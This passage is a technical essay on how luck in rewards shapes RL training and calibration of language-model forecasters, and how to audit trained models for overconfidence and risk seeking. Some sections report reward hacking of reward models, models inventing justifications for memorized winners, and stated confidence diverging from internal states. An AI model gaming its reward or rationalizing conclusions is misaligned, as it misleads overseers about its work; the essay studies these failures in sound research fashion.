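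In mathematics, the randomness also comes from the model's own sampling, so making a correct proof more likely is real progress, whereas a winning trade may only have been lucky. Suppose the best arm in the bandit above gave a reward of 1 only 40% of the time and 0 otherwise. A β of 4 would favor switching to it from an arm worth 0.6, even though its average reward would be only 0.4.

As with errors in a reward model's scores, the variance of the rewards comes partly from real differences between the actions and partly from luck. If a policy chooses the safe action and the gamble equally often, real differences contribute 0.01 and luck contributes 0.12, so 92% of the variance is luck. For a fixed piece of mathematics with a reliable checker, the luck part is zero. Exponential utility rewards the sum of the two parts. A trainer who wanted only the exploration could apply it to each action's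 average reward, but that average can't be determined from a single noisy outcome.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes TTT-Discover, a system that trains a model while searching for one outstanding solution, such as a very fast piece of code. Only the best result matters to the user, so the system uses exponential utility to favour the upper tail. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains that TTT-Discover chooses β for each group to concentrate the weights e^{βR} by a fixed amount, about as much as ignoring half the group would.

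Setting β automatically in this way would be hazardous with noisy rewards. For a group of eight safe attempts and eight gambles, three of which won, the rule sets β to about 4.5, far above 1.67, where the preference switches to the gambles. The rule also makes β larger when the rewards are closer together, so even if the attempts differed only by measurement noise, it would concentrate the weight on the luckiest ones.

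### Risk-averse training with a similar aim

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is also designed to increase exploration, but it gives extra weight to low rewards. A 0-or-1 reward has almost no tail, so the method combines the scores of five questions into a bundle. Its objective gives extra weight to the worst 20% of bundle scores, normal weight to the next 60% and none to the best 20%. It is related to CVaR but uses more of the data.

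Models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.65% on six difficult mathematics tests when trained with RiskPO, compared with 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Ren and colleagues also tested a risk-seeking version that emphasized the best bundles. That version's entropy fell sharply, and its accuracy on an easier test rose only from 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%.

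RS-GRPO and RiskPO both give hard problems more weight, although they seem to contradict each other. RS-GRPO measures risk across the attempts on one problem, where a rare high reward means that the model has solved something hard. RiskPO measures it across bundles of problems, where a low score means that the bundle contains problems the model can't yet solve. The risk-seeking version of RiskPO gave hard problems less weight, which probably explains why it stalled. None of these results shows how such training would affect a model's choice between a safe payment and a gamble.

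### Evidence from random environments

The arithmetic above predicts that filtered fine-tuning and best-of-k training will teach a language model to gamble when outcomes are partly luck and rewards are graded. No published experiment appears to test this directly. The experiments by Paster and colleagues come closest, but they used small models trained from scratch on games. RAGEN's filter, which *RAGEN-2* tested on slippery ice, selects prompts rather than successful attempts.

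*Trade-R1* (2026) reports a related problem in which models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on market returns memorize past winners and invent justifications for choosing them. Its remedy is to check that the evidence, reasoning and decision agree before rewarding a profitable trade. This is a reason to worry about luck in rewards, but it doesn't show what further effect a data filter would have.

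*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether the luck of one outcome can affect an agent's later choices through its written notes, without any change to the model's parameters. Each of the 256 tasks offered two tools, one that had worked in 80–93% of past runs and one that had worked in 50–70%. A model read about a run whose outcome the experimenter had assigned, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool after seeing that lesson, the full record of both tools and the latest result.

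After the better tool failed by chance, the 11 models tested switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of cases on average, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Bad luck therefore pushed these models away from a good choice, much as in the hot stove effect. When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson had almost no measurable effect, so there was little sign that the models copied bad choices that had succeeded.

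This is weak evidence about filtered training, because these models could check each lesson against the record, whereas a model fine-tuned on winning attempts sees no record of the losses. The effect was much smaller in tasks whose record stated that failures were independent. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge a decision by what was known beforehand, the 11.6% fell to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the models were given the same neutral instruction for successes and failures, which allowed them to write that nothing needed to change.

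The missing experiment would be inexpensive. A researcher could give a small language model many versions of the choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a 40% chance of a reward of 1. Separate copies of the model could then be trained on all attempts, only the winning attempts, or best-of-four scores, with several random seeds for each. A version with 0-or-1 rewards would test whether the harm depends on graded rewards.

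## Averaging luck out of the training signal

A gamble that wins 40% of the time beats a sure reward of 0.6 whenever it wins. If a trainer ran the same gamble 25 times and used the average reward, that average would beat 0.6 only about 1.3% of the time, so a filter for high scores would almost never keep the gamble. But averaging works only when the outcomes are separate draws from comparable situations, and any given election or football game happens only once.

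### What an average removes

A single outcome of an event with a 70% chance has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average of n independent outcomes has a variance of 0.21/n, which is 0.0084 for 25 outcomes. The typical distance from 70% is therefore 46 percentage points for a single outcome and 9 for the average of 25.

| What the trainer scores forecasts against | Average value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
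| One outcome | 0.70 | 0.2100 |
| One outcome, used for 16 rollouts | 0.70 | 0.2100 |
| Mean of 25 independent outcomes, each with a 70% chance | 0.70 | 0.0084 |
| Mean of 25 independent outcomes, each with a 60% chance | 0.60 | 0.0096 |

Sixteen rollouts on one event reduce the noise from the forecasts the model happened to sample, but not the luck in how the event turned out.

Averaging outcomes doesn't change what the Brier score teaches, because its gradient is linear in the outcome. After an outcome y, the push on a forecast q is 2(y − q). Replacing y with an average of comparable outcomes leaves the expected push at 2(p − q) and, with 25 outcomes, cuts its variance from 0.84 to 0.034. The same holds for a policy gradient that subtracts the group's mean reward. The advantage of forecast i is then

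$$A_i = 2y\,(q_i-\bar q)-(q_i^2-\overline{q^2})$$

where the bars denote averages over the group. This is also linear in y.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is not linear, so averaging the outcomes changes its expected update, and in the earlier example it improves it. That example compared forecasts of 0.70 and 0.95 for a 70% event. With single outcomes, the division gave the 0.95 forecast an expected advantage of +0.4, because it was closer to the outcome 70% of the time. When the forecasts are scored against the average of 25 outcomes, the 0.95 forecast is closer only if at least 21 are "yes", which happens 9% of the time, so its expected advantage falls to −0.82.

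The benefit shrinks if the outcomes are related. If each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

With 25 outcomes and a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the average is 0.029, about the same as with seven independent outcomes. Averaging doesn't reduce the variance when the outcomes always agree, as do the labels for AlphaBet's forecasts of one event on several dates.

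Poor matches bias the training signal. The last row of the table shows the 70% event pooled with events that have a 60% chance. Any one such average is still much closer to 70% than a single outcome is, but the matching error of 10 percentage points has the same sign every time. The model therefore learns it, whereas errors from luck cancel over thousands of questions.

Pooling can also hide differences that the model could have learned. Suppose an event has an 80% chance in half the pooled cases and a 60% chance in the other half, and the prompt reveals which is which. A model trained on single outcomes would eventually learn to say 80% and 60%, while one trained on the pooled rate would learn to say 70% for both, which adds 0.01 to its average Brier score. Bereket and Leskovec raise this objection to training on estimated probabilities, since a model trained to match the estimates has less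 opportunity to become more precise than they are. They add that good estimates may not exist beforehand.

### Replacing the result with a win rate

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report the most direct test of averaging for a language model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state, at any point in an NFL football game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. They used the betting market's estimate as an independent comparison.

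Singh and colleagues first used the Brier score to compare each forecast with the final result of its game. This failed, and they give two causes. First, the result is a single draw from the probability the model is meant to learn, so the reward varies widely and pulls the model toward whichever team won. Second, when the model reasoned in words before forecasting, training turned the reasoning into "incoherent arguments".

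They addressed the first problem by replacing the result with the win rate in similar past situations. A trainer could, for instance, group past plays by score, time remaining and field position, and find how often the team with the ball went on to win. If it won 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% would get the best reward whatever happened in the current game. The rate comes from recorded results, so nobody has to label anything.

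For the second problem, they stopped the reward from training the reasoning directly. One version of the model stated a probability without reasoning. Another reasoned first, but a mask excluded the reasoning tokens from the gradient update, so the reward acted only on the tokens that stated the forecast. The reasoning can still shift a little because the same parameters produce both parts of the response. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a milder separation in DCPO, which trains both reasoning and confidence tokens but gives them separate advantages.

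With the win-rate reward and direct prediction, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much larger commercial model that had no special training. This training needed no human labels or supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary training had destroyed the reasoning that supported the model's forecasts, but training with the mask preserved it.

The trained model's Brier score was no better than that of the untrained commercial model or of a tabular estimator. The market kept a small lead, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that none of the three had. The tie with the tabular estimator is about what one would expect, because the reward is highest when the model reproduces the win rates. The experiment shows that averaging can produce calibrated forecasts, but it doesn't show that a language model trained this way forecasts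 better than the table used to compute its reward.

Masking keeps the reward from reaching the reasoning, so the model can't learn from the reward to weigh evidence better or to search for the right news. That may matter little in football, where a few numbers describe most of the situation, but it could matter a great deal for a question about an election.

### Why single outcomes worked elsewhere

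Several earlier experiments had trained calibrated forecasters on single outcomes, although Singh and colleagues write that reinforcement learning had not been studied for this kind of forecast. Bereket and Leskovec used gene experiments, Turtel and colleagues used Polymarket questions, and *Future-as-Label* used news events.

A larger experiment followed in August 2026, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues. They trained the 120-billion-parameter open model GPT-OSS on 7,076 questions about news events, each with one recorded outcome. The model made eight forecasts per question, and the update subtracted the mean reward of the eight from each forecast's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. On 965 other questions, the ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.043 when the reward was the log score and to 0.057 when it was the Brier score. The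 average Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165 with either reward.

Some of this gain probably came from learning that most events in the data don't happen. Only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", and the trained models made many more low forecasts than the original. But AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.741 with the log score and to 0.751 with the Brier score, so the models also got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. All five proper scores in the comparison lowered the ECE. The smallest improvement, to 0.095, came from a score that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%.

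Single outcomes can be enough because training averages across questions. In Bereket and Leskovec's artificial data, about 500 questions shared each category's parameters, so the model learned the observed frequencies without anyone calculating a win rate. A language model shares parameters more loosely across similar questions, so it also pools their outcomes, and it can learn during training which questions are alike.

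The small number of independent outcomes is a more likely explanation for the failure in football than noisier labels. A game has well over a hundred plays, and all of them are labeled with the same final result. A batch of 500 plays from five games therefore contains only five outcomes, while the gene experiments used 512 questions per batch. Label noise is a less likely cause because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome never exceeds 0.25, so the winner of an NFL game is no noisier than the answer to a closely contested Polymarket question.

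The update rule matters even more. If the football model was trained with standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would have pushed its forecasts toward 0% and 100% even with unlimited data. The win-rate reward would also have fixed this, because it gives each play one fixed target instead of two possible ones, so the division can no longer affect wins and losses differently. Better calibration with the win rate therefore supports the noise explanation only if the single-outcome run left out the division.

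A comparison on the same plays could separate these explanations. One model would train on single results with RLOO, another on single results with standard GRPO, and a third on win rates. If the RLOO model matched the one trained on win rates, GRPO's division by the standard deviation was the problem. A trainer with a failing forecaster can try removing the division before switching to win rates, since removing it is easy, while building a table of comparable cases takes work and can introduce bias.

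### Does outcome training teach models to rationalize?

Training on outcomes might also damage the reasoning behind a forecast. In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) state that rewarding a single realized outcome can produce "outcome-rationalizing reasoning", meaning arguments that explain the result instead of following from the evidence. They cite no study for this claim. However, they later suggest win-rate rewards and gradient masking as remedies, and elsewhere they credit both to the football study, so the claim probably comes from that study.

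In the football study, however, Singh and colleagues describe arguments that had stopped being coherent, whereas a rationalization is a coherent argument for a conclusion reached on other grounds. The incoherence resembles the ungrammatical fragments that Turtel and colleagues saw in 2025. In both cases, the reward did not depend on the text before the final number, so noisy updates could change that text in any way.

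A model can rationalize an outcome only if it knows something about it. The model writes its reasoning before the program scores its forecast, so the first time it sees a question, it has no result to explain. After a "yes" outcome, training reinforces whatever reasoning led to high forecasts, good or bad. Over many questions, an unbiased update favors arguments that lead to accurate forecasts, because the lucky and unlucky results cancel. Rationalization becomes possible if the prompt leaks the answer or if the model sees the same questions repeatedly and memorizes their outcomes.

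*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a forecaster can earn higher rewards by moving toward 0% or 100%, whether or not its reasoning supports such confidence. This is true for a single lucky outcome, but under a proper scoring rule the strategy lowers the average reward unless the model has memorized the outcomes. The paper proposes training on labels besides the outcome to make this kind of overfitting harder.

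*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning "teaches models to rationalize predictions rather than derive them transparently". In its experiments, models forecast past events under instructions to act as if they didn't know the outcomes. Models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest explanations, but their forecasts differed most from forecasts made without knowing the outcomes. This is evidence of rationalization, but it happened because the models already knew the outcomes, and the study didn't vary the training reward.

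There is also evidence that training on outcomes can improve reasoning. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) compared a model's explanations before and after such training. The original model mostly summarized recent news. The trained model started from a base rate, adjusted it for specific developments and revised its estimate as it went, although it was neither prompted nor directly rewarded for doing so. The comparison is descriptive, so it doesn't show that the more careful-looking reasoning caused the better forecasts.

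*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding a model's reasoning. It used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which many people judged each item, so a model can be compared with the whole spread of human answers. The average distance from that spread was 0.0649 when the reasoning was rewarded with a proper score and 0.0628 when it was rewarded by whether a sampled answer was right. The difference wasn't robust across the three training runs. The paper concludes that a proper score matters where training acts directly on the answer probabilities.

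A calibrated probability is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning before it is sound. Bereket and Leskovec give the same caveat about their own gene models. One proposed remedy is to grade the reasoning directly. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reviews systems that score a forecaster's research against a written list of criteria. This gives feedback before the event is settled and doesn't depend on luck. But someone has to choose good criteria, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without forecasting any better.

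### Running the same action many times

Unlike a football match, a simulator can repeat the same situation with fresh luck. *Bongard* (2026) uses simulated environments to train a model to judge the consequences of actions. From a given position, the program tries every legal action and labels each with a distribution of outcomes. The distribution comes from repeated runs or, where an exact solver exists, from calculation. With 20 legal actions and 25 runs of each, one position requires 500 runs. The resulting frequency depends on how play continues after the action, so it measures the action's value for one particular way of continuing.

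When the number of runs is fixed, repeating situations is often worse than covering new ones. Suppose the correct update varies between situations with a variance of 0.04, and luck adds 0.21 to the variance of each run's update. With one run in each of 1,000 situations, the average update has a variance of (0.04 + 0.21)/1,000 = 0.00025. With 25 runs in each of 40 situations, the variance is 0.04/40 + 0.21/1,000 = 0.00121, nearly five times as large. Luck contributes 0.00021 to both figures, so the difference comes from the number of situations covered.

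Repeating runs of the same situation makes sense when new situations are scarce or slow to set up, as in a laboratory where preparing a cell line takes weeks and testing another dish takes an hour. It also helps when the training method is not linear in the reward. Filters, best-of-k scores, exponential utility and GRPO's division by the standard deviation all treat one lucky extreme result differently from an average of several results, and spreading single runs over more situations doesn't correct that. A trainer who wants to fine-tune only on successful trades or experiments should average repeated results before applying the filter.

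### Subtracting the luck that one can measure

Sometimes a trainer can see part of the luck and remove it from the score. In poker, a player who gets a strong hand will usually win money, however well they play. AIVAT, a method for evaluating poker players, corrects the result for chance events such as the deal, and for the random choices of players whose strategy is known. The general formula for one chance event is

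$$R_{\text{adjusted}} = R-\left(V_{\text{after}}-\mathbb E[V_{\text{after}}]\right)$$

Here R is the money won, V_after is an estimate of the position's value after the cards are dealt, and the expectation is over all possible deals. The correction averages zero by construction, so it doesn't change the player's expected score, even if the estimate is inaccurate.

Suppose good cards are worth 10 on average, bad cards are worth −10, each comes up half the time, and everything else that affects a hand's result adds a variance of 9. The raw result then has a variance of 109. Subtracting the value of the cards reduces this to 9, so a trainer needs about a twelfth as many hands for the same precision. If the trainer wrongly estimates the values as 5 and −5, the variance is 34, but the average is still correct.

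The guarantee depends on knowing the probabilities of the chance event, which is much harder for a market than for a deck of cards. A trainer can split a trade's return into the part that came from the whole market and a remainder that may reflect skill. If a stock usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and the market rises 2% while the stock rises 4%, the remainder is 1%. But because the market's expected return is not zero, subtracting its full return, rather than only the unexpected part, removes any reward for taking market risk. That changes what the model learns to prefer, so the trainer should do it only on purpose.

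A group baseline already removes some luck when rollouts share it. Suppose one trade is better than another by 1 point on average, and each day the market adds the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points, to both. If the two rollouts trade on the same day, subtracting the group mean cancels the market's contribution. If they trade on different days, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, much larger than the 1-point advantage. Shared luck helps in comparing trades that the market affects equally, but not in comparing forecasts, because each outcome raises the scores of forecasts that leaned toward it and lowers the scores of those that leaned away.

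For forecasts, a later market price can stand in for the final result. Suppose an event has a 70% chance today, and next week's price will be 60 or 80 cents with equal probability. The price has the same average as the outcome, but its variance is 0.01 instead of 0.21. It also arrives sooner. Xu and colleagues warn that such rewards reduce variance but introduce bias, since prices can reflect thin trading, herding and participants' mistakes. A model trained on prices will learn any systematic error in them, and its training gives little reward for correcting the market's mistakes.

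### More outcomes per update

The simplest way to average out luck is to use a larger batch. A trainer needs about 336 independent outcomes to tell a 70% event from a 75% one with a margin of two standard errors. A lower learning rate has a similar effect to a larger batch, because smaller steps spread the averaging over many updates, but it slows training.

The LessWrong post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* compares this to ordinary training on text. A language model is sometimes penalized for an excellent prediction because the next word was a typo, but these errors average out as the learning rate falls. The analogy holds when updates are unbiased. GRPO's division biases them, so averaging over more updates makes the model converge more reliably on the wrong forecast.

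The number of forecasts can overstate how much luck is averaged out. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe, uses 16 questions per step with 32 forecasts each. That is 512 forecasts but at most 16 independent outcomes. Splitting the same 512 forecasts across 64 questions, with eight each, would include four times as many outcomes. The recipe goes through its 1,024 questions twice, and the second pass adds no new outcomes. Most of the improvement comes in the first pass.

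A trainer can generate more forecasts whenever computing power is available, but can run out of real outcomes and then has to wait for new events or find past ones that the model doesn't already know about.

### Averaging the forecasts afterward

A team can also average several forecasts from the finished model, as the seven-forecast ReMax ensemble did. This reduces the scatter between forecasts but doesn't change the model's parameters or correct any error the forecasts share. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. Forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90% average to 70%, which reduces the excess Brier penalty from a mean of 0.027 for the separate forecasts to 0. Forecasts of 90%, 95% and 100% are all too high, so averaging them to 95% barely changes the penalty, from 0.064 to 0.063.

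Xu and colleagues report that the gains from an ensemble depend on how different its forecasters' errors are. A weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats the others' errors. In one study they describe, discussion between models improved accuracy when the models were different but not when they were copies of the same model. Making seven forecasts for each question also costs seven times as much as making one.

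Averaging attempts doesn't remove overconfidence that they all share, so the forecasts need to be rescaled. Xu and colleagues describe a separate calibrator, trained on outcomes and crowd forecasts, that outperformed fine-tuning the forecaster. They recommend comparing the two methods with equal data and computing power, since reinforcement learning may get credit for fixing a distortion that could also be fixed by a correction that takes little computing power.

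### When a learned model supplies the reward

With RLHF, the uncertainty lies in the reward model. It always gives the same text the same score, so scoring a response again doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and a policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. A trainer can instead train several reward models and average their scores or penalize their disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews such methods, including one that uses the lowest score from any of the models and another that subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance between their scores.

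For example, suppose three reward models score one response 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and all three score another 0.55. The first response has the higher average, 0.6, but its variance is 0.06. Subtracting the variance as a penalty lowers its score to 0.54, so the second response ranks higher. Both methods reduced the exploitation of reward model errors in earlier experiments, but they require training and running several models. They fail when every model makes the same mistake, because the models then have no disagreement to penalize.

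Such penalties can create risk aversion if the reward models are trained on outcomes that depend on luck. Suppose several models each estimate the value of a gamble from their own 25 outcomes. Their estimates of the gamble will differ by chance, but their estimates of a safe payment won't, so a variance penalty favors the safe payment even when the average estimates are equal. If all the models are trained on the same 25 outcomes, their estimates may agree but be wrong. Training on more outcomes solves both problems, but adding more reward models trained on the same outcomes doesn't.

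Ono and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs only one reward model. They argue that the sign of the advantage matters most, because a wrong sign makes training reinforce a bad response. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip the sign:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

Here A_j is the response's advantage, h_j is the reward model's internal description of the response, and h̄ is the group average of those descriptions. Training multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε sets how much error to guard against.

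With an advantage of 0.2 and an ε of 0.05, a response whose description is 2 units from the group average has a Δ of 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.5, which halves the advantage. At a distance of 8 units, Δ is 0.025 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes the response less likely instead of more likely. Ono and colleagues leave such negative multipliers in place. In tests on summarization and instruction following, judged by a stronger reward model, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate than ordinary training, an ensemble and two other methods in most settings.

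This check doesn't carry over to forecasts scored against real events, because there is no reward model whose weights could be wrong, and the sign of a single advantage is supposed to vary with luck. Shrinking the small advantages would also upset the balance between gains and losses that makes accurate probabilities score best under the Brier score. In the example with forecasts of 0.70 and 0.95, the higher forecast gains 0.044 after a "yes" and loses 0.206 after a "no". Both numbers have to count at full size, because discarding the small gains would push forecasts toward 50%.

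### Correcting wrong grades

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) addresses grading errors by estimating how often the grader is wrong and adjusting the rewards. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a wrong answer gets credit and ρ⁻ the chance that a right answer doesn't. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

where r̃ is the recorded grade, 0 or 1. With a ρ⁺ of 10% and a ρ⁻ of 20%, a recorded 1 counts as 1.29 and a recorded 0 as −0.14. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

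The correction removes bias but adds variance. In this example, if half the answers are right, the reward's variance rises from 0.25 to 0.51. When the update only subtracts the group's mean, the correction multiplies every advantage for a question by 1/0.7, so it matters mainly where error rates differ between questions. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

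Applying the same formula to outcome noise would cause overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a trainer treats the 30% of cases where it doesn't happen as grading errors, setting both error rates to 30%. The formula then counts a "yes" as 1.75 and a "no" as −0.75. The average is 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, so the Brier score would train the model to forecast 100%. The formula is appropriate for the rarer case in which the recorded outcome is wrong, such as when a prediction market settles a question incorrectly.

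## Testing a trained model for overconfidence and risk seeking

An auditor should compare the trained model with the checkpoint it started from, using the same questions and prompts for both, because a fault in the trained model may predate the training, as it did in the models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested. The auditor should test forecasts first, because a model's choice between gambles can't be interpreted without knowing the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes.

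### Questions the model can't already know

The test should use events whose outcomes became known only after training ended. Even then, the answer can leak into the test. A search tool may return an article that its publisher updated after the event, or the person who wrote the question may have known the result and worded it accordingly.

Leakage makes a model look less overconfident than it is. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of the questions it has to forecast. If one question in five reveals its answer and the model always gets those right, its overall accuracy is 76%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 25 percentage points to 19.

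A forecasting model's accuracy can depend heavily on the evidence in its prompt. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, from July 2026, tests Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on forecasting questions with a form of RLVR. The model was right on 86–94% of questions when a news article in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on 26–33% otherwise. An article can mention the correct answer without leaking it, for instance by listing the candidates before an election. But an auditor with limited time should first check for leaks in the questions where an article mentions the answer.

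Measuring overconfidence requires comparing accuracy with stated confidence. The same model was right about 37% of the time at almost every sampling temperature, while its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

### How much of the error is chance

If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 independent events a 70% chance, the share that happen will still vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If only 63 of them happen, that is weak evidence of overconfidence, but 630 out of 1,000 would be strong evidence because the standard error would be about 1.4 points.

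This holds only if the forecasts concern separate events. The reliability diagram for Eternis-Forecaster plots 3,020 forecasts, but these are ten attempts at each of 302 questions. With ten bins, that is about 30 questions per bin, so the standard error at 70% is about 8 points. To account for the repeated attempts, the researchers computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

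Chance also inflates the ECE, because the ECE averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their signs, so random errors can't cancel between bins. With 1,000 independent forecasts spread evenly over the scale, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 with ten bins and about 0.10 with 100 bins. Very wide bins can make the ECE too low, because errors within a bin can cancel. If events forecast at 72% happen 80% of the time and equally many events forecast at 78% happen 70% of the time, a bin that holds both shows no gap. Two ECEs are comparable only if they use the same bins and similar numbers of events.

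A simulation shows how much of an ECE could be due to chance. The auditor simulates an outcome for every event from the model's stated probability, computes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the real ECE is higher than nearly all the simulated ones, chance is a poor explanation.

Since the ECE doesn't show whether forecasts are too extreme or too timid, it also helps to fit a line:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})}=a+b\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

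Here q is the stated probability. A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1, and a slope b below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. If events forecast at 90% happen 75% of the time and events forecast at 10% happen 25% of the time, b is 0.5. The auditor has to clip forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% before the fit, and should report how many there were.

The auditor should report the Brier score alongside these measures, because a model can lower its ECE by moving its forecasts toward the base rate. To compare two checkpoints, the auditor takes the difference between their Brier scores on each event and averages the differences. This removes much of the variation caused by some events being harder to forecast than others.

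### Reading confidence from internal states

An overconfident model may still contain better information than its stated probabilities show. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tests this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. The researchers trained a probe on Eternis-Forecaster's activations to predict whether each answer would be correct.

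On the test questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. The stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and much too high above it. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right only 44% of the time. The question prompts describe a reward that favors honest confidence, equal to Damani and colleagues' RLCR reward minus one point. If the developers trained on that reward, the overconfidence came from something other than the reward.

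The result for Eternis-Forecaster is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the model's overconfidence is mainly a failure to report what it knows. The probe and the stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and a simple curve fitted to the stated confidence on the same answers might have corrected the calibration just as well. In the paper's mathematics experiment, such a curve gave a slightly lower ECE than the probe for a model trained to report its confidence, 0.125 compared with 0.143.

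The results for GLM-4.5-Air are better evidence of hidden information. Its probe lowered the ECE from 0.255 to 0.102 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.783 compared with 0.691. The ranking advantage remained after the researchers removed attempts whose reasoning had revealed a probability. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054, but the improvement in ranking could have been due to chance once they removed such attempts. None of the forecasting comparisons probed the same model before and after outcome training, so they can't show whether training caused the gap between internal and stated confidence. The mathematics experiment probed Qwen3-8B before and after DCPO training. The probe's lead in AUROC over the model's token probabilities was smaller after training, 0.06 compared with 0.14, but those problems have fixed answers rather than noisy outcomes.

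The written reasoning is a weaker guide. When the researchers removed one news article from a prompt, the forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, and in 23% of those the reasoning changed no more than it ordinarily varies. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster, skipping the reasoning barely changed the stated confidence. An auditor who reads the reasoning for signs of doubt may therefore miss what determined the forecast.

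### The Metaculus comparison

In public tournaments, AI forecasters have been catching up with professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot.

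These results make it hard to argue that current forecasting systems are badly overconfident overall, since overconfidence would worsen their proper scores. But the results don't show how training affected the underlying models. In the tournaments that Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes, developers enter their own bots, which may do more than submit one model's answer. A bot that averaged several forecasts and rescaled the result could do well even if training had made its underlying model overconfident. Metaculus also runs major models on one fixed prompt, which removes most of these differences between bots. Those models still differ in size, data and training method, so a higher rank can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

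### Choices between gambles

The simplest test of risk attitude gives the model a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with the same expected value. With about 200 independent pairs, a test at the usual 5% significance level can distinguish a model that gambles 60% of the time from one that gambles 50% of the time in about 80% of cases. Detecting a 55% preference equally often takes about 780 pairs. Asking one question 200 times is no substitute, because it measures only the model's answer to that question.

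When two options have exactly the same expected value, a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either, so any habit it has for breaking ties looks like a strong preference. For example, in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount that varied from question to question. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol switched to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens, so they gambled when the gamble was worth one token more on average and took the sure payment in a tie. Testing only the tie would have made both models look completely risk-averse.

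Varying the sure amount gives the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the model values the same as the gamble. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, a certainty equivalent of 8 means that the model gives up 20% of the expected value to avoid the risk. A certainty equivalent above 10 indicates risk seeking.

The gambles should also differ in skew, since some learning rules favor frequent small gains and others can come to favor rare large ones. The three gambles below all have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, so an agent whose choices depend only on mean and variance would treat them alike.

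| Gamble | Payoffs | How often it beats a sure 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 20 or 40, equally likely | 50% |
| Rare large gain | 50 with a 20% chance, otherwise 25 | 20% |
| Rare large loss | 10 with a 20% chance, otherwise 35 | 80% |

If a model gambles only in the last row, it may have learned to pick whichever option wins most often. If it gambles only in the second row, it may be picking the option with the largest possible payoff. A generally risk-seeking model would gamble in all three rows.

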